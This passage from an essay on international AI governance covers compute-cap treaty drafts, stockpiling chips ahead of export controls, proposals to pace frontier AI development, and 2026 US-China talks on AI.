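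An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Two sides have 1 unit of wealth each, and each values every doubling of it equally. If they cooperate, the total grows and they divide it. One side could instead hold out for 90% of the total, at some risk that the talks collapse and leave each with 1 unit.

| | Total grows from 2 to 4 | Total grows from 2 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share | 2 | 1,000 |
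| A share of 90% | 3.6 | 1,800 |
| Highest risk of collapse worth taking for the 90% | 46% | 8% |
| One side's share under Nash's rule if it arms and the fallbacks become 1.5 and 0.5 | 65% | 53% |

The larger total gives both sides a strong reason to settle, and arming changes the division much less. This reduces the reward for arming but does not remove it.

All of this depends on how the two sides value wealth. A side that valued every unit of wealth equally would accept a risk of about 44% to get 90% of the larger total. Governments also care about their position relative to their rivals, which cannot improve for both sides at once. Tom Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a country leading in AI might come to produce nearly all of the world's output just by growing faster. A rival that believed this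 would doubt that a good share today could protect it later.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another Forethought essay, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses how groups with different values might trade so that each gets much of what it wants from a very large future. Threats could spoil this, because a group could gain by preparing to create things that another group finds terrible. Drexler's argument does little to address this problem, since the harm a group can do may grow along with total resources. Surrogate goals would make such threats less damaging but no less profitable.

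### A ceiling on computing power

Limits on AI development usually apply to computing power, or compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how capable a system is. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

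The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times the 10²⁴ limit. Owners of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would also have to let it be monitored. The team calls many of its numbers best guesses that would need further study.

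The same ceiling applies to everyone, so a country couldn't earn a higher one by buying chips or training larger models beforehand. But the draft lets people keep using current AI applications. A company that finished a powerful model just before the agreement took effect might keep a system that nobody else could legally match, and a country with more chips could run more copies of it. Holdings on the starting date would therefore serve partly as a baseline, although the draft assigns no shares. If negotiators instead limited each country to a percentage of the chips it already had, stockpiling would be rewarded directly, as extra output was for Chinese refrigerant makers.

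The draft also responds to refusal more forcefully than most treaties do. Members could take "protective actions" against any state that seemed to be trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. These range from trade restrictions to sabotage and, in extreme cases, military action against its computing clusters. This would leave a state that refused the agreement worse off, which a baseline cannot do by itself. But a nuclear-armed state might not believe the threat, so the agreement would still need the consent of both the United States and China.

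### Buying chips before the rules change

American export controls on chips for China show how buyers respond when they expect a limit. The United States imposes these controls without China's agreement, but Chinese companies have several times had months of warning that stricter rules were coming. The Financial Times, Reuters and The Information reported the chip and memory purchases below, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, published its own sales figures.

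| Product | Purchases before the restriction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A800 and other AI chips | Four Chinese internet companies ordered $1 billion for 2023 and $4 billion for 2024 | October 2023 |
| ASML's machines | China's share of machine sales rose from 8% in early 2023 to 46% in the third quarter | Dutch licences required from September 2023 |
| Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Chinese buyers provided about 30% of its revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024 | December 2024 |
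| Nvidia's H20 chips | Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion in the first three months of 2025 | April 2025 |

Chinese companies had other reasons to buy. The A800 orders came after ChatGPT set off a race to build language models, and the H20 orders followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in January 2025. ASML said that most of its 2023 shipments to China filled orders from 2022 or earlier. But Reuters' sources said that Samsung's Chinese customers were stockpiling because they expected American restrictions, so at least some of the buying was a rush to beat them. How much is unclear, as with the refrigerant plants.

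The American government can reduce the rush to buy chips before new export rules take effect by giving less notice. In October 2023 it told Nvidia that new rules applied immediately instead of after 30 days, which blocked chips ordered for later delivery. On 16 November 2026 it announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there. The rule took effect three days later, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Governments negotiating a treaty on compute would find it hard to do the same, because the talks would give buyers months of warning.

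The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own chips (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Slowing the companies in front

The 2026 proposals focus on the speed of development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It argues that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that this is a request to prepare for later coordination, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated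 research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or pause. The letter names no baseline, so a company that took it as a sign of coming limits would have a reason to get further ahead before they arrive.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI companies as facing the same problem as in the arming example, with each at a disadvantage if it slows down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps to address it. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

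Amodei wants to gain time for safety work without sacrificing companies' commercial advantage or the American lead. He names no baseline, but this goal takes the current ranking of companies and countries as one, which favors the leaders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects on these grounds, arguing that regulation would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. Amodei prefers regulation because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

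In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed training its next model until January.

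Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model with the help of the previous one, and its rival is 90 days behind. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to 180 days, cutting the company's lead from a full generation to half of one. A company that finished a model the day before the law took effect might avoid one wait, so the law would have to cover existing models to prevent a rush to finish before then.

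American companies might lose less to Chinese ones than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work, for example by training on American models' output. On that estimate, American companies that delayed releasing new models would also slow their followers. Limits on American compute or on automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the United States could slow its own companies without China's consent. But the estimate is uncertain, and a government that relied on it too heavily could lose the lead.

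| Proposal | Who must agree | What the leader would give up | What happens to a party that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Each company | Part of a future windfall | It may lose goodwill |
| Treaty with benefit sharing | The leading states, and the states they want to attract | Some technology or money, and training without oversight | Members might restrict its trade in AI products |
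| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | The United States and China, then others | Larger models and the chance to reach superintelligence first | Members could impose sanctions or, at the extreme, attack its computing clusters |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The US government, then other governments | Nothing yet | The letter sets no penalty |
| Amodei's plan | Companies for the evaluators, legislators for the speed limit, China for the global step | Some speed, and part of its lead in capability | American law would bind domestic companies; China would face export controls either way |

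### Where the United States and China stand

Amodei's global step depends on talks that have barely begun. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and neither passage mentions limits on development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two countries to discuss pacing itself in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

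On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this into a written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither has explained how it would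 monitor compliance.

China would probably want access to advanced chips in return for accepting limits. Export controls leave it worse off without an agreement, so lifting them is the most obvious thing the United States could offer. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination while keeping the controls, and Anthropic has said democracies should avoid squandering their lead in compute. On these terms, China would gain little from an agreement except the added safety of a slower race.

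In early December, senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the calls to slow down, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He supported the incident channel but said the two countries should first agree on which accidents they must report. The status of both the channel and the dialogue was unclear, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Fudan University researchers, discussing an earlier Anthropic report on a possible pause, concluded that a pause would work only if both countries took part.

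American consent is also doubtful. VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may pass an AI bill, but the White House may respond coldly, according to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their dispute over chips still unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
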